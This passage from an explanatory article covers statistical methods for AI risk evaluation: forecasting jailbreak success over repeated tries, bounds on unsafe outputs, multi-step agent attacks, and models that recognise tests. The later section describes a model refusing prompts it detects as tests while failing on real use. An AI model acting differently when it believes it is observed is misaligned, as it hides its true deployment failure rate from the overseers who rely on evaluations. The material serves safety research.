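S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 60% of prompts succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 84% should succeed within 1,000.

One test of the method covered 159 harmful requests, three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method that used each request's observed success rate had an average error of 12.04 points. It treated a request with no successes in 100 tries as one that could never succeed, which is the same mistake as reporting a textbook interval of zero width.

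Which of two attacks succeeds more often can also depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to spelling and capital letters worked less often on the first try than an attack from a trained model, but more often within 15 tries.

These predictions apply only to the sampled requests and the tested combination of attack, model and judge. The attacks in the main test also succeeded on 72% to 100% of requests within 1,000 tries. If no try succeeds, the data cannot determine α and β, so the method does not help.

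An earlier method from Anthropic uses data from prompts that have not yet caused a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that the model assigned to a harmful answer, even when it did not produce one. They extrapolated from the ten highest-risk prompts in a small sample to the highest-risk prompt in a much larger one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same source.

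*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) instead calculates a lower bound on how many answers a model will give to a given prompt before the first unsafe one. It treats each prompt as having its own failure rate.

If a harmful task has several steps, the risk also depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failed attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a test in which an AI agent makes ten attempts at each of four steps and never succeeds. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The agent could make at least 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

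Both figures require that the agent's chance of success at a step, whatever happened in earlier steps, be no higher in deployment than in the test. Test results cannot establish this. Suppose the target's software has a hidden flaw in 5% of campaigns, and every step succeeds in those campaigns and fails in the rest. Testing the steps separately would give a success rate of 5% for each. Multiplying these rates gives 0.25% for two steps in a row, but the true rate is 5%.

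### Models that behave differently when they detect a test

Current models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Williams and colleagues found an even clearer difference for conventional tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 labeled as evaluations at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of tests, but 5.4% of real conversations.

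The evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness of a test had little effect on open-weight reasoning models. But Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on a safety benchmark.

If a model behaves differently in testing than in deployment, no confidence interval can correct for the difference. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of test prompts as tests and refuses them all, but fails on 5% of the prompts it takes for real use. Its failure rate in the test is 0.05%, so it has an 86% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, in which case the evaluator reports an upper bound of 0.99%. If the model mistakes 5% of real requests for tests and refuses those too, its failure rate in deployment is 4.75%. A larger test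 can move the bound even further from the deployment rate. Two failures in 3,000 prompts, for example, would give a bound of 0.21%, which is accurate only for the test.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem. In the simulated deployments of Williams and colleagues, three measures of test awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic. If a test remains easy to recognize, an evaluator may draw no conclusion from it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.
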